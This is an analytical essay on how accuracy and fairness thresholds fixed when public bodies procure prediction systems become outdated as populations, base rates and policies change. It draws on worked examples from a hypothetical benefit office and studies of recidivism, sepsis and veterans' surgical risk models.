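# When performance and fairness thresholds set before deployment go out of date

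## What is fixed before deployment, and what it is meant to guarantee

Public bodies use prediction systems to sort more cases than their staff could examine individually. A benefits agency scores claims for signs of error or fraud, a college scores its students for the risk of dropping out, and some US courts see a score for the chance that a defendant will reoffend. Officials then decide, partly based on the score, whom to investigate, help or detain. Any such system makes mistakes, and these affect people who had no say in buying it. So before deployment, the public body usually tries to set how accurate the system must be and how evenly its mistakes must be spread across groups.

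Officials set the thresholds at one moment, using data on one population under one set of rules. The data, the population and the rules can all change while the numbers in the contract stay the same. A criterion may then become outdated, meaning that staff can still compute it and the system may still meet it, but it no longer tracks the harm or benefit for which officials chose it.

### Three numbers and the documents that hold them

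Most prediction systems produce a score, and somebody has to choose the operating threshold, the score above which the system flags a case. Suppose the score is a calibrated probability *s* that an agency paid a claim wrongly, and the agency counts a missed case as *c* times as bad as a needless investigation. Flagging the claim then does less expected harm than leaving it alone when *c* × *s* > 1 − *s*, or *s* > 1/(1 + *c*). For criminal risk scores, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates of *c* from 2.6 to upwards of 15, which move the threshold from 28% down to about 6%. Far more people are flagged at the lower threshold, entirely because of a judgement about how much worse a missed case is. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that even agreeing to use a *c* is a moral commitment.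 In their example, skin-cancer detection, it assumes that one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

An acceptance criterion is the level of performance or fairness that a system must reach before the public body buys it or puts it into use. The criterion is meaningful only for a stated operating threshold, which is the score above which the system flags a case. If a supplier's system passes the test when it flags claims scoring above 0.3, that does not show it would pass with a threshold of 0.2.

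A review trigger is a threshold, monitored after launch, that requires a named person to act when it is crossed. For example, the head of the fraud unit must order a new test if fewer than 40% of the claims flagged in a quarter turn out to be wrong. If the rule names nobody, the figure can fall below the threshold without anyone having to act.

In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) follow a requirement through six phases: needs assessment, tender, supplier evaluation, contract, acceptance test and monitoring in use. Their examples include override buttons and audit logs, but a threshold for error rate can go through the same phases. The buyer can make it a mandatory requirement in the tender, which excludes bids that don't meet it, an evaluation criterion, which earns better systems more points, or an acceptance condition,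 which the buyer verifies before the system goes live. If precision only earns points, an imprecise system can still win on price.

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities. In one city, ten evaluators each scored every bid from 1 to 15 on headings such as the project plan, then met to choose three finalists for a live demonstration. Some of the cities also do a risk assessment before they buy, and use it to require regular monitoring of systems they class as high-risk. This assessment is a natural place to set review triggers, though a city can also write them into the contract. Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, proposes procurement rules with triggers for recommissioning a system.

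### The measures, and a benefit office to try them on

For example, a benefit office might use a system to screen 10,000 claims a year, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. In each group, the office has paid 10% of claims wrongly. The system flags 80% of the wrongly paid claims and 10% of the correct ones. Each claim falls into one of four boxes, depending on whether it was wrongly paid and whether the system flagged it.

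| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly paid, flagged (true positives, TP) | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Wrongly paid, not flagged (false negatives, FN) | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| In order, flagged anyway (false positives, FP) | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| In order, not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 6,480 | 1,620 | 8,100 |

Nearly all the measures in this field are ratios of those counts.

| Measure | Formula | Value in each group |
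|---|---|---|
| Base rate (*p*) | (TP + FN) / all cases | 10% |
| True-positive rate (TPR), or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% |
| False-negative rate | FN / (TP + FN), or 1 − TPR | 20% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 47% |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all cases | 17% |
| Impact ratio | Group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate | 1.00 |
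| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 89% |

Measuring calibration requires the scores as well as the flags. A score is calibrated if, among cases scored at *s*, a share *s* turn out positive: P(positive | score = *s*) = *s*. For example, about 20% of the claims scored at 20% should prove wrong. For fairness, this should hold within each group. The gap between groups on any measure is one group's value minus the other's, in percentage points. Fairness drift is a change in that gap over time.

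The system wrongly flags only one sound claim in ten, yet more than half of its flags are wrong because sound claims outnumber bad ones nine to one. Precision is *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR), which here is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%.

Accuracy is misleading when few cases are positive. A program that flagged nobody would be right about 90% of claims, one point more than the real system. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues open with a similar example, in which an app with 99.8% accuracy for melanoma might do no better than one that always answers "no melanoma", because the disease is so rare.

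The impact ratio comes from employment, where the four-fifths rule treats a value below 0.80 as a warning sign, and it is used in the bias audits under New York City's hiring-tool law. It needs care in a fraud unit, where being selected means an investigation rather than an interview, so the most-selected group has grounds for complaint. The meaning of "positive" can also reverse. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied a college system that predicts whether students will succeed, where a false positive is a struggling student whom no adviser contacts. If a contract limits "false positives" without defining the positive case, it is unclear which errors it limits.

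The benefit office's contract requires overall precision of at least 40%, and true-positive and false-positive rates that each differ by no more than 5 points between the two groups. The system meets these requirements, with 47% precision and no gap in either rate. The precision floor limits the time investigators waste and ensures that at most six in ten investigations fall on people whose claims were in order. The limit on the false-positive gap keeps people with sound claims from being much more likely to be investigated just because they belong to group B. The limit on the true-positive gap keeps the office from catching errors in one group while overlooking them in the other.

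Even in this simple case, the acceptance test is imprecise because Group B has only 200 wrongly paid claims a year. If the two true-positive rates were equal at 80%, the standard error of the measured gap would be √(0.16/800 + 0.16/200), about 3.2 points, and chance alone would put the measured rates more than 5 points apart in roughly one year out of nine. This calculation assumes that the office investigated all 10,000 claims to find out which were wrongly paid. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues count measurement, including the choice of test data and the treatment of uncertainty, as one of four value-laden choices behind any claim that a system is accurate enough. The others are which metrics to use, how to balance them and where to set the pass mark.

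### Why a contract cannot demand every kind of fairness

Requiring equality on every fairness measure does not work, as a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use, showed. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that defendants labelled high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend in both groups. Each side had correctly calculated a different measure.

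Chouldechova's explanation is a single equation, which follows from the definitions alone. A system correctly flags a share *p* × TPR of the population. For each correct flag it makes (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Divide by the share of people who do not have the condition, and the false-positive rate comes out:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and true-positive rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. The false-positive rates are then proportional to *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is each group's base rate. In the data Chouldechova used on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, which makes this factor 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. Any score with equal precision and true-positive rates for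 the two groups would therefore have a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version of this result for scores rather than flags. They required calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the condition, and equal average scores across groups for people who do not. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The benefit office's table shows no conflict between fairness criteria because both groups start with a base rate of 10%. In the next section, the base rates differ.

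The buyer can partly get around the problem by giving each group its own threshold. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a worked example with two groups whose base rates are 50% and 30%. Any single threshold gives the 50% group a higher false-positive rate. Lowering the 30% group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false-positive rate to 26.9%, the same as the other group's. This makes the rates equal by wrongly flagging more people in the group that had been better off, without helping anyone in the worse-off group. It also means that people with the same score can be treated differently depending on their group.

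Adding more fairness criteria doesn't help either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy even two of the three standard criteria: equal score distributions across groups, equal score distributions across groups among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for a given score in every group. It also proves that, even when base rates are equal, a score that passes any finite checklist violates some other criterion as long as the groups' data differ at all. So the benefit office's clean table doesn't rule out violations of criteria it leaves out.

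A serious reply is that nobody signs a contract demanding exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allow small margins between groups and find many models that keep false-positive rates, false-negative rates and precision all close together, even when base rates differ moderately. Their experiments on five real datasets support this. Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that near-equality on all their conditions requires near-equal base rates or near-perfect prediction. Bell and colleagues' result is consistent with that proof and shows that "near" can be loose enough to be useful. The 5-point tolerance in the benefit office's contract is this kind of margin. The conflict is still real, but it grows gradually as base rates diverge, and a buyer who knows the base rates can work out beforehand how severe it will be.

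Somebody still has to choose what to protect, and the right choice depends on what happens to the people flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false-negative rates for a screening test that leads only to a second look, equal false-positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a physician reads. The benefit office limited the gaps in error rates between groups and set a minimum for overall precision, but it did not limit the gap in precision between groups. That policy is defensible where a flag leads to a check and the groups have the same base rates, but the office based it on one year's facts.

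### Where the numbers come from

The law mostly does not set these thresholds. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems, a category that includes many in public services, but gives no figure. The European Commission's *Article 9* text of the Act requires developers to test such systems before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but leaves the numbers to them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the technical standards now in preparation to settle procedure and leave the hard choices to providers, most of whom may assess their own compliance. The duties are not yet in force. An amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them in July 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December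 2027 as the new date for the Act's listed high-risk uses.

City officials want more help than this. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asks vendors for performance figures but can't judge them: "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" Several interviewees wanted clear thresholds. The templates that cities share deliberately leave thresholds to each city, so that each can set its own tolerance for risk. Vendors test on their own private datasets, so 92% from one and 88% from another may not be comparable. Some vendors also refused to break their accuracy figures down by demographic group. A buyer dealing with such a vendor could not check the benefit office's 5-point clause.

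*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) is the closest look at vendors' own reports. It studies the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions that the GovAI Coalition, a network of US state and local governments, created for vendors to fill in. Two reviewers scored 39 completed forms on a three-point scale, and the team interviewed 19 vendors and public officials. Vendors described their products' purpose well, but 21 of the 39 forms gave no performance results, though 18 of those 21 mentioned a metric. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". On another form, the vendor answered the performance question with a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time.

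The benefit office would learn nothing from a claim of 90% accuracy alone, because the program that flags nobody also achieves 90%.

The vendors had reasons for disclosing little. They assumed competitors could obtain anything they wrote to a government through public-records requests, and many build on another company's model and cannot see how that company trained it. The forms were voluntary and often public, so they probably understate what a vendor would disclose in a confidential tender with a contract at stake. The products also include chatbots and permit tools, for which a false-positive rate is not always the natural measure. Still, Kuehnert and colleagues advise governments not to rest a technical evaluation on the forms, and that advice seems right. A pass mark copied from a vendor's brochure is based on how the product performed on the vendor's data rather than on what the public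 body needs.

Many purchases involve no pass mark. Johnson and colleagues found that cities most often acquire AI tools without a formal tender, through purchasing cards, free subscriptions, donations or another government's contract, and that they frequently accept the vendor's standard terms.

### Why fix the numbers at all

If the numbers are so unreliable, a buyer might prefer to stay flexible and judge the system by its results. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, partly supports this approach. It recommends evaluating high-risk systems against meaningful outcomes where they operate, rather than relying only on audit procedures set beforehand. The timing of contracts is another reason to stay flexible. The cities in the study by Johnson and colleagues had to sign before they could access the system, they seldom renegotiated, and several employees regretted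 their terms once harms appeared.

One reason to fix criteria before bidding is that suppliers can compete fairly only if they all know what they have to reach, and evaluators can rank them only on a common measure. The officials whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed also defended standard procedures as a guard against corruption. Someone who writes a criterion after the bids are open can tailor it to a preferred bidder.

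Fixed criteria are also meant to provide legal certainty, so that the supplier knows what counts as delivery and the buyer has a definite standard to enforce when delivery falls short. One IT director in the interviews refused to buy from a vendor that called its performance data "proprietary", and could do so because city policy already ruled out that answer. But a fixed criterion does little unless someone has the authority to reject purchases that fail it. In cities where reviewers lacked that authority, purchases that failed the city's standards often went ahead.

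The impossibility results may provide the best argument for fixing measures and thresholds before deployment. If base rates differ, almost any system looks fair on some measure and unfair on another, so each side can pick the measure that suits it after the fact. This happened in the COMPAS dispute, where the two sides also disagreed about whether "high risk" should begin above a score of 4 or of 7. If the courts had committed to one measure and one cutoff beforehand, critics could still have called the choice wrong, but the developer could not have chosen its measure after seeing the results. Committing in advance also protects the supplier from a buyer who has second thoughts and applies a standard that nobody had mentioned.

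### A failing system and an outdated criterion

Suppose the benefit office tests its system and finds a true-positive rate of 80% in group A and 68% in group B. This 12-point gap exceeds the 5 points the contract allows, so the system has failed, and the office can reject it or make the supplier repair it. The criterion has worked as intended, since it was included to catch this kind of neglect.

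Now suppose the figures stay the same, but the office changes how it responds to a flag. When it signed the contract, a flag led to a phone call. Now the office suspends payment until an investigator has reviewed the claim. The false-positive rate is still 10% and precision is still 47%, and 900 people a year with sound claims temporarily lose their income. The system meets the contract, but the criterion is outdated because the office accepted a 10% false-positive rate when a false alarm took five minutes of someone's time. Even retraining the model from scratch could leave this problem in place.

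An office that relies on an outdated criterion will report success while the harm grows, and it will have no breach of contract to act on. The opposite mistake is to call a sound criterion outdated whenever the system fails to meet it, which lowers the standard while appearing justified.

Some criteria were unsound from the start. A program that flagged nobody would have met a demand for 85% accuracy on the first day. McConvey and colleagues found subtler cases when they tried six methods of adjusting a dropout-prediction system's outputs, using 168,550 student records from an Ontario college and only the access that a buyer would have. The adjustments moved errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them favoured students who were already better off, because the researchers' versions of those methods treated a group's size as the sign of disadvantage. Fairness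 figures on a dashboard could converge while the errors affecting students stayed the same or got worse, even with no change in the population or the rules. The study covered only one college and simulated the purchase.

An office cannot tell from its error rates alone which of these situations it is in. The benefit office's error rates are the same the day before it starts suspending payments as the day after. To notice the change, someone has to know that the office chose 10% because a flag meant a phone call. The contract records only the limits, not the reasons for them.

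## When the population changes

When the benefit office decided to begin suspending payments, someone could have connected that decision to the old 10% false-positive rate. But a population can change without any decision by the office. Claimants move away or find steadier work, others take their place, and after a few years the system scores people who differ from those in its acceptance test.

### Three kinds of shift

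Input shift is a change in the mix of cases while the chance of a positive outcome for each kind of case stays the same. Suppose a system correctly gives every claim a score of either 5% or 40%, and the office flags the 40% claims. Then a warehouse opens nearby and hires people on irregular hours, which makes earnings harder to report, and the share of claims scoring 40% rises from a tenth to a fifth. Precision stays at 40% because the scores are still accurate. But the false-positive rate rises from 6.6% to 13.6% because a larger share of people with sound claims now have the kind of earnings that the system flags.

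Base-rate shift is a change in how common an outcome is, without a change in what the positive or negative cases look like. For example, a disease can become rarer while its symptoms stay the same. The true-positive rate depends only on the positive cases and the false-positive rate only on the negative ones, so neither rate changes. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that fairness criteria based on these two rates carry over unchanged when base rates shift within groups. Other fairness criteria can drift even when the system stays the same.

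Relationship shift is a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. If a charity starts checking people's evidence before they apply, the system may receive the same inputs for their claims as before, while far fewer of the claims are wrong.

| | What changes | What stays the same | Measures that hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift | The mix of cases | The chance of a positive outcome for each kind of case | Calibration, if the score was right for each kind of case |
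| Base-rate shift | How common the outcome is | What positive and negative cases look like | True-positive and false-positive rates |
| Relationship shift | The chance of a positive outcome for a given kind of case | Possibly the mix of cases | None for certain |

Real populations usually change in several of these ways at once, but considering each change separately shows which numbers in a contract can stay the same while something important changes.

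### Group B's base rate falls to 4%

Of *N* claims, *pN* are wrong, and the system flags *pN* × TPR of them. It also flags (1 − *p*)*N* × FPR of the claims that are in order. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two. Dividing the first by the second instead gives the odds that a flag is right:

precision / (1 − precision) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [TPR / FPR]

In the benefit office, the true positive rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 10%, a ratio of 8. With a base rate of 10%, the odds of an error are 1 to 9 before looking at the score. Multiplying those odds by 8 gives 8 right flags for every 9 wrong ones, so precision is 47%.

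The formula also works on hospital data. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model caught 62% of the sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 12.4% of the other stays. From these rates, the formula gives a precision of 14.5%, which matches what the researchers measured. At that precision, there are about six false alerts for every true one.

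Suppose many of the group B claimants whose claims went wrong move away, and the newcomers resemble people whose claims were in order. Group B's base rate falls from 10% to 4%. Group A and the system stay the same.

| Group B | Base rate 10% | Base rate 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly paid, flagged | 160 | 64 |
| Wrongly paid, not flagged | 40 | 16 |
| In order, flagged anyway | 180 | 192 |
| In order, not flagged | 1,620 | 1,728 |
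| Precision | 47% | 25% |

Three in four investigations in group B now fall on people whose claims were in order. The contract's 40% precision floor was meant to keep that share to at most six in ten, but it applies to the whole office, where 704 of 1,616 flags (43.6%) are right. The true-positive and false-positive rates are still 80% and 10% in both groups, so the gaps between the groups are zero and the system meets every clause. Accuracy has risen slightly, from 89.0% to 89.1%.

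The floor could not have detected this. Even if group B's base rate fell almost to zero and nearly all of its 200 or so flags were wrong, overall precision would still be 41%, because group A supplies most of the flags.

A person in group B with a sound claim still has a 10% chance of being investigated, the same as someone in group A with a sound claim. Needless investigations in group B have risen only from 180 to 192. Someone who thinks fairness means equal error rates could see nothing wrong with this.

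The same score no longer means the same risk in both groups. Suppose the office flags claims scoring above 30% because it decided that a 30% chance of an error justifies an investigation. The fall in the base rate multiplies the odds behind every group B score by (0.04/0.96) / (0.10/0.90), or 0.375. A group B claim with a score of 30% now has a 14% chance of containing an error. The office is therefore investigating people in group B on evidence it would consider too weak in group A.

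The office could correct this by raising group B's threshold to about 53% on the old scores, which corresponds to a true chance of 30%. But the system would then miss more of group B's wrongly paid claims. If that lowered the group's true-positive rate by more than 5 points, the office would breach the error-rate clause, even though the contract allows it to leave the threshold unchanged.

The contract's test has also become less reliable. Group B now has only 80 wrongly paid claims a year, so the standard error of the gap in true-positive rates is √(0.16/800 + 0.16/80), or about 4.7 points. Even if the system treats both groups identically, chance alone will put the measured gap above 5 points in roughly two years out of seven, up from one in nine before.

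A relationship shift could produce the same 4% base rate with different consequences. Suppose nobody moves, but the charity's checks prevent three in five of group B's errors, regardless of how the system would have scored the claims. The system receives the same inputs and still flags 340 group B claims, of which only 64 are now wrong. Precision in group B falls to 19%. The group's false-positive rate rises to 14.4% because the system still flags many of the claims that the charity corrected. The gap with group A's rate is 4.4 points and overall precision is 41.4%, so the system again meets the contract.

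*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that flags patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. In the first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case, a precision of about 5%. In February 2021 the hospital began applying the model to a much broader range of patients, and the number rose to 136, a precision of 0.7%. Among the original kind of patient it was still about 22, so a check on those patients alone would have missed the drop in precision. Retraining the model would not settle whether 136 is acceptable. Davis, Walsh and Matheny say it may still be workable, but that the hospital should weigh it against the cost of screening.

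### Eleven years of veterans' operations

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, used records from US veterans' hospitals to study how gaps between groups develop. They trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, have an unplanned return to hospital or develop pneumonia within 30 days, then tested the models on every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The whole dataset covers 1.74 million operations. The models follow the design of a risk calculator from the American College of Surgeons, but these versions ran only on past records and did not guide anyone's care.

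The share of operations performed on women rose from 7.6% to 11.5% while the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%, and the pandemic disturbed all the outcome rates in 2020.

Davis and colleagues left one version of each model unchanged and recalibrated the other whenever its calibration across the whole patient population noticeably worsened, choosing the mildest correction that helped. Over the ten years, they recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

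At the start, in 2013, all three models were 9 to 12.5 points more accurate for women than for men. But the readmission and pneumonia models detected a smaller share of women's complications than of men's, by 14 and 18 points respectively. Complications were rarer among women, and a single threshold tends to flag fewer people in a lower-risk group, which produces fewer false alarms but more missed cases.

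Without recalibration, overall accuracy and calibration got worse in all three models. The gaps between groups behaved less uniformly.

| Gap | Model left alone | Model recalibrated for all patients together |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men, accuracy, readmission | Widened | Returned to near its 2013 size |
| Women and men, accuracy, mortality | Widened | Widened less |
| Women and men, accuracy, pneumonia | Widened | No detectable difference from leaving it alone |
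| Women and men, calibration, pneumonia | Narrowed | Stayed steady, and ended up larger than in the model left alone |
| Black and white patients, accuracy, pneumonia | Widened | Still widened |
| Black and white patients, accuracy, readmission | Stable | Stable |

The pneumonia model's calibration gap between men and women narrowed because its predictions for men got worse, while its less well calibrated predictions for women stayed about the same. Recalibration then improved the predictions for men more than those for women, and the gap returned. By that measure alone, recalibration made the model less fair, even though predictions got better for men and no worse for women.

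The pneumonia result was clearly bad for Black patients. Accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but it fell faster for Black patients. Recalibration raised accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap that had opened between them.

Men account for 91% of the operations, and Davis and colleagues think this imbalance probably explains why recalibration favoured men. The benefit office example shows how that can happen. After group B's base rate falls to 4%, among claims that score 30%, 30% are wrong in group A and 14% in group B. If the two groups' scores had the same distribution before the change, recalibrating for both groups together lowers a score of 30% only to about 27%, because most of the claims come from group A. The new score is a little too low for group A and still about twice the true rate for group B.

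Recalibration also changed which errors the readmission model made. It restored overall accuracy, but the model then identified a smaller share of readmissions than it had in 2013. Without recalibration, that share had been rising. Whether the recalibrated model is better depends on whether the hospital cares more about missed readmissions or false alarms.

The study is exploratory. The researchers used a strict significance threshold of 0.01, but they tested many trends without correcting for multiple comparisons. The figures for women also come from much smaller samples. The widening accuracy gap between men and women appeared in all three models, so it is better supported than any single result for pneumonia. The researchers could compare only Black and white patients because splitting the data into quarters left the other groups too small.

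### A tool built on an older generation

Criminal justice agencies use risk tools built on data from people who grew up in an earlier period. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, tested how this affects predictions, using data on 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. They trained models on people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict whether someone would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24. They then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s, who came of age when arrests in the city were falling steeply.

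They measured the error by regressing actual arrests on the predicted probabilities. A slope of 1 means the predictions match what happened. On the older cohort, the slopes were 0.97 for a model using six classic risk factors, such as sex, family poverty and low self-control, and 0.99 for a model with 35 factors. On the younger cohort, the slopes fell to 0.53 and 0.64. The six-factor model therefore overpredicted arrests by about 89% (1/0.53 is 1.89) and the larger model by 56%.

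Robert Sampson, who co-wrote the study, has since given both figures, which are correct for different models, without saying which model each came from. His essay for Vital City puts the overprediction at "more than 50%", and *What We Get Wrong About Crime, Character, and Responsibility*, a summary of his 2026 book *Marked by Time*, puts it at "nearly 90 percent".

An acceptance criterion could easily miss an error of this size. A common measure for risk tools is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who was later arrested has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The 35-factor model's AUC fell from 0.730 on the older cohort to 0.712 on the younger one. If a court had required at least 0.70, the model would still have passed, even though it overstated the risk of arrest by more than half, scoring people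 at 50% when their chance of arrest was about 32%.

The ranking of young people by risk had also worsened, by more than the AUC suggests. Montana and colleagues compared the riskiest quarter according to the old models with the riskiest quarter according to models trained on the younger cohort. On average, only 53% of the people in one group were also in the other. When they tried different kinds of model on the older cohort alone, the overlap was between 65% and 98%, so the choice of method does not explain most of the disagreement.

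Part of the cause was a much lower base rate of arrest in the younger cohort. But the relationship between some risk factors and arrest had also changed. Having a first-generation immigrant caregiver was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older cohort and a higher risk in the younger one. Having a single caregiver became a much stronger predictor, while low self-control and being male were about as predictive as before. Lowering every score by the same amount would therefore not fix the tool.

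The tool overstated risk in all three racial groups the study compared, with slopes between 0.45 and 0.60 for the six-factor model, so a fairness test that only compares one race with another would miss most of the problem.

These results may not carry over to courts. The study followed a sample of the general population, while courts score people whom the police have already arrested. Montana and colleagues tried to approximate the court population by adding arrests at age 17 or 18 to the models, which reduced the overprediction to about 67% and 35%. They say the next step is to repeat the test on people already in the justice system. An arrest also partly reflects what the police do. An earlier analysis of the same data attributed roughly half the difference between cohorts to behaviour and half to enforcement. A bail reform can likewise change recorded outcomes even if nobody behaves differently.

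Montana and colleagues concede that the alternative to risk tools is a human judge, whose sense of risk may also come from an earlier period. That is a strong argument against simply dropping the tools but a weak one for leaving them alone, since an agency can check a tool against recent arrests and correct it more easily than it can correct a judge's intuition. Yet Montana and colleagues note that agencies commonly go ten years or more without updating their tools, and that New York City used one to predict missed court dates from 2003 until 2020 without an update.

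In the Vital City essay, Sampson argues that updates are a minimum and cannot solve the problem alone. Models would also have to account for how the meaning of risk factors changes from one cohort to the next, which Sampson concedes will be difficult. Sampson also argues that absolute risk matters most, because a tool can correctly pick out the riskiest people in a group even when none of them is very dangerous. That seems right wherever a score helps decide whether to detain someone. Chicago's arrests happened to be falling, but the error can also go the other way, since a tool trained in a quiet period would underpredict if arrests rose.

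### More alerts from the same threshold

Hospitals' patient populations changed within a few weeks in the spring of 2020, whereas the changes described above took years. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from a widely used commercial model that warns staff of possible sepsis. They used a threshold score of 6 throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

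From three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, their patient count fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while the model's daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%, and was 23% two weeks later.

The share of patients with alerts rose partly because the hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which kept healthier patients away. But if the only change had been that patients without alerts stayed away, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have brought the share to only 14%. The rest of the rise must have come from patients who were sicker, or who at least received higher risk scores from the model.

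The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many. Davis and colleagues cite the episode as a case of drift that disrupted a model's performance, but Wong and colleagues counted alerts and did not measure accuracy. The extra alerts may have been at least as accurate as the earlier ones, since precision tends to rise when more patients are seriously ill.

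Even accurate alerts can be a problem when staff are short. Wong and colleagues add that many hospitals designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infections, so that response may not have suited patients with COVID-19. A hospital might choose a threshold of 6 because its nurses can follow up the alerts it produces in a normal week. The threshold would then also depend on an assumption about workload, which can fail even if precision and the true-positive rate don't change.

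### Steady averages and conflicting measures

The sepsis study has no figures by group, and the cohort study found errors in every group it examined. The veterans' data are the most direct evidence that a model's average performance can stay stable while its performance for one group declines relative to others. Recalibration kept the pneumonia model's overall calibration stable, but its accuracy for Black patients kept slipping relative to white patients. *KAISEN* (2026), which proposes a way to audit clinical risk models, notes that most audits look at a model at a single point in time, so they would not detect a gap that opens later. More frequent updating does not guarantee that every group benefits, either. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* explains that many methods for continual updating promise only that the model will do better on average across the whole population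 over some years, so it can do worse for a particular group throughout that time.

Monitoring each group separately would reveal such a gap, but which group appears worse off may depend on the measure. After group B's base rate falls to 4%, the benefit office flags 12.8% of group B's claims and 17% of group A's. The impact ratio drops from 1.00 to 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold, so group A is worse off on that measure. Group B is worse off on precision, because an investigation in that group is now much more likely to be needless. The error rates are the same for both groups.

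The same conflict appears in real data from the veterans' pneumonia model. Over the same ten years, although nobody adjusted the model, the calibration gap between men and women narrowed while the accuracy gap widened. A hospital whose contract limited only the calibration gap would have recorded steady progress, even though most of that narrowing came from worsening predictions for men.

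## When policy or practice changes what the outcome means

Officials can change the rules even when the people a system scores stay the same. The benefit office did this when it began suspending payments. A court may also start reminding defendants of their hearings, or an agency may redefine what it counts as an error.

### Bail reform and old predictions

In the United States, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Many judges see a score that estimates the chance that the defendant will miss court or be rearrested. In 2018 John Logan Koepke and David Robinson argued in *Danger Ahead* that bail reform can make these scores too high, producing what they call "zombie predictions". The tools learn from defendants whom courts released under the old rules. A reform then adds help, such as text reminders or transport to the courthouse, and fewer people miss their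 hearings. The tool has no input for this help, so it produces the same score as before.

Suppose 20% of defendants with a certain score used to miss court, and reminders now prevent a quarter of those absences. Their true risk is now 15%, but the tool still puts it at 20%. A court that supervises everyone above 18% would supervise these defendants even though their current risk is below its threshold. If the reminders reduce everyone's risk in the same proportion, a minimum AUC requirement would probably not reveal the problem, just as it would not have for Chicago's younger cohort.

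There is good evidence that this kind of help works. In two New York City field studies, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) found that a clearer summons form and text reminders reduced missed court dates by 13% to 21%. The studies covered low-level offences, so the effect may differ for people facing serious charges. The Intercept (2020) describes a similar problem in Kentucky, where the risk tool counted the lack of a permanent address against defendants. A local manager of the Bail Project, a charity that pays people's bail, said its homeless clients do return to court with its help. This is only one person's account, but it fits the mechanism that Koepke and Robinson describe.

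The evidence on whole reforms is more mixed. Ouss and Stevenson found no detectable change in missed court dates or pretrial crime after Philadelphia prosecutors stopped asking for cash bail for many offences in 2018. New Jersey nearly eliminated cash bail in 2017. Its judiciary reported that the court appearance rate fell from 92.7% in 2014 to 89.4% in 2017, while the share of released defendants who faced new serious charges rose from 12.7% to 13.7%.

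Neither result shows whether the scores became too high. When a reform leads judges to release more people, the court starts to observe outcomes for defendants it would previously have jailed. New Jersey's appearance rate could therefore have fallen even if each defendant had become more likely to appear. Comparing calibration before and after the reform would be a better test. Revalidations of pretrial tools typically report the AUC, which doesn't show whether scores are too high.

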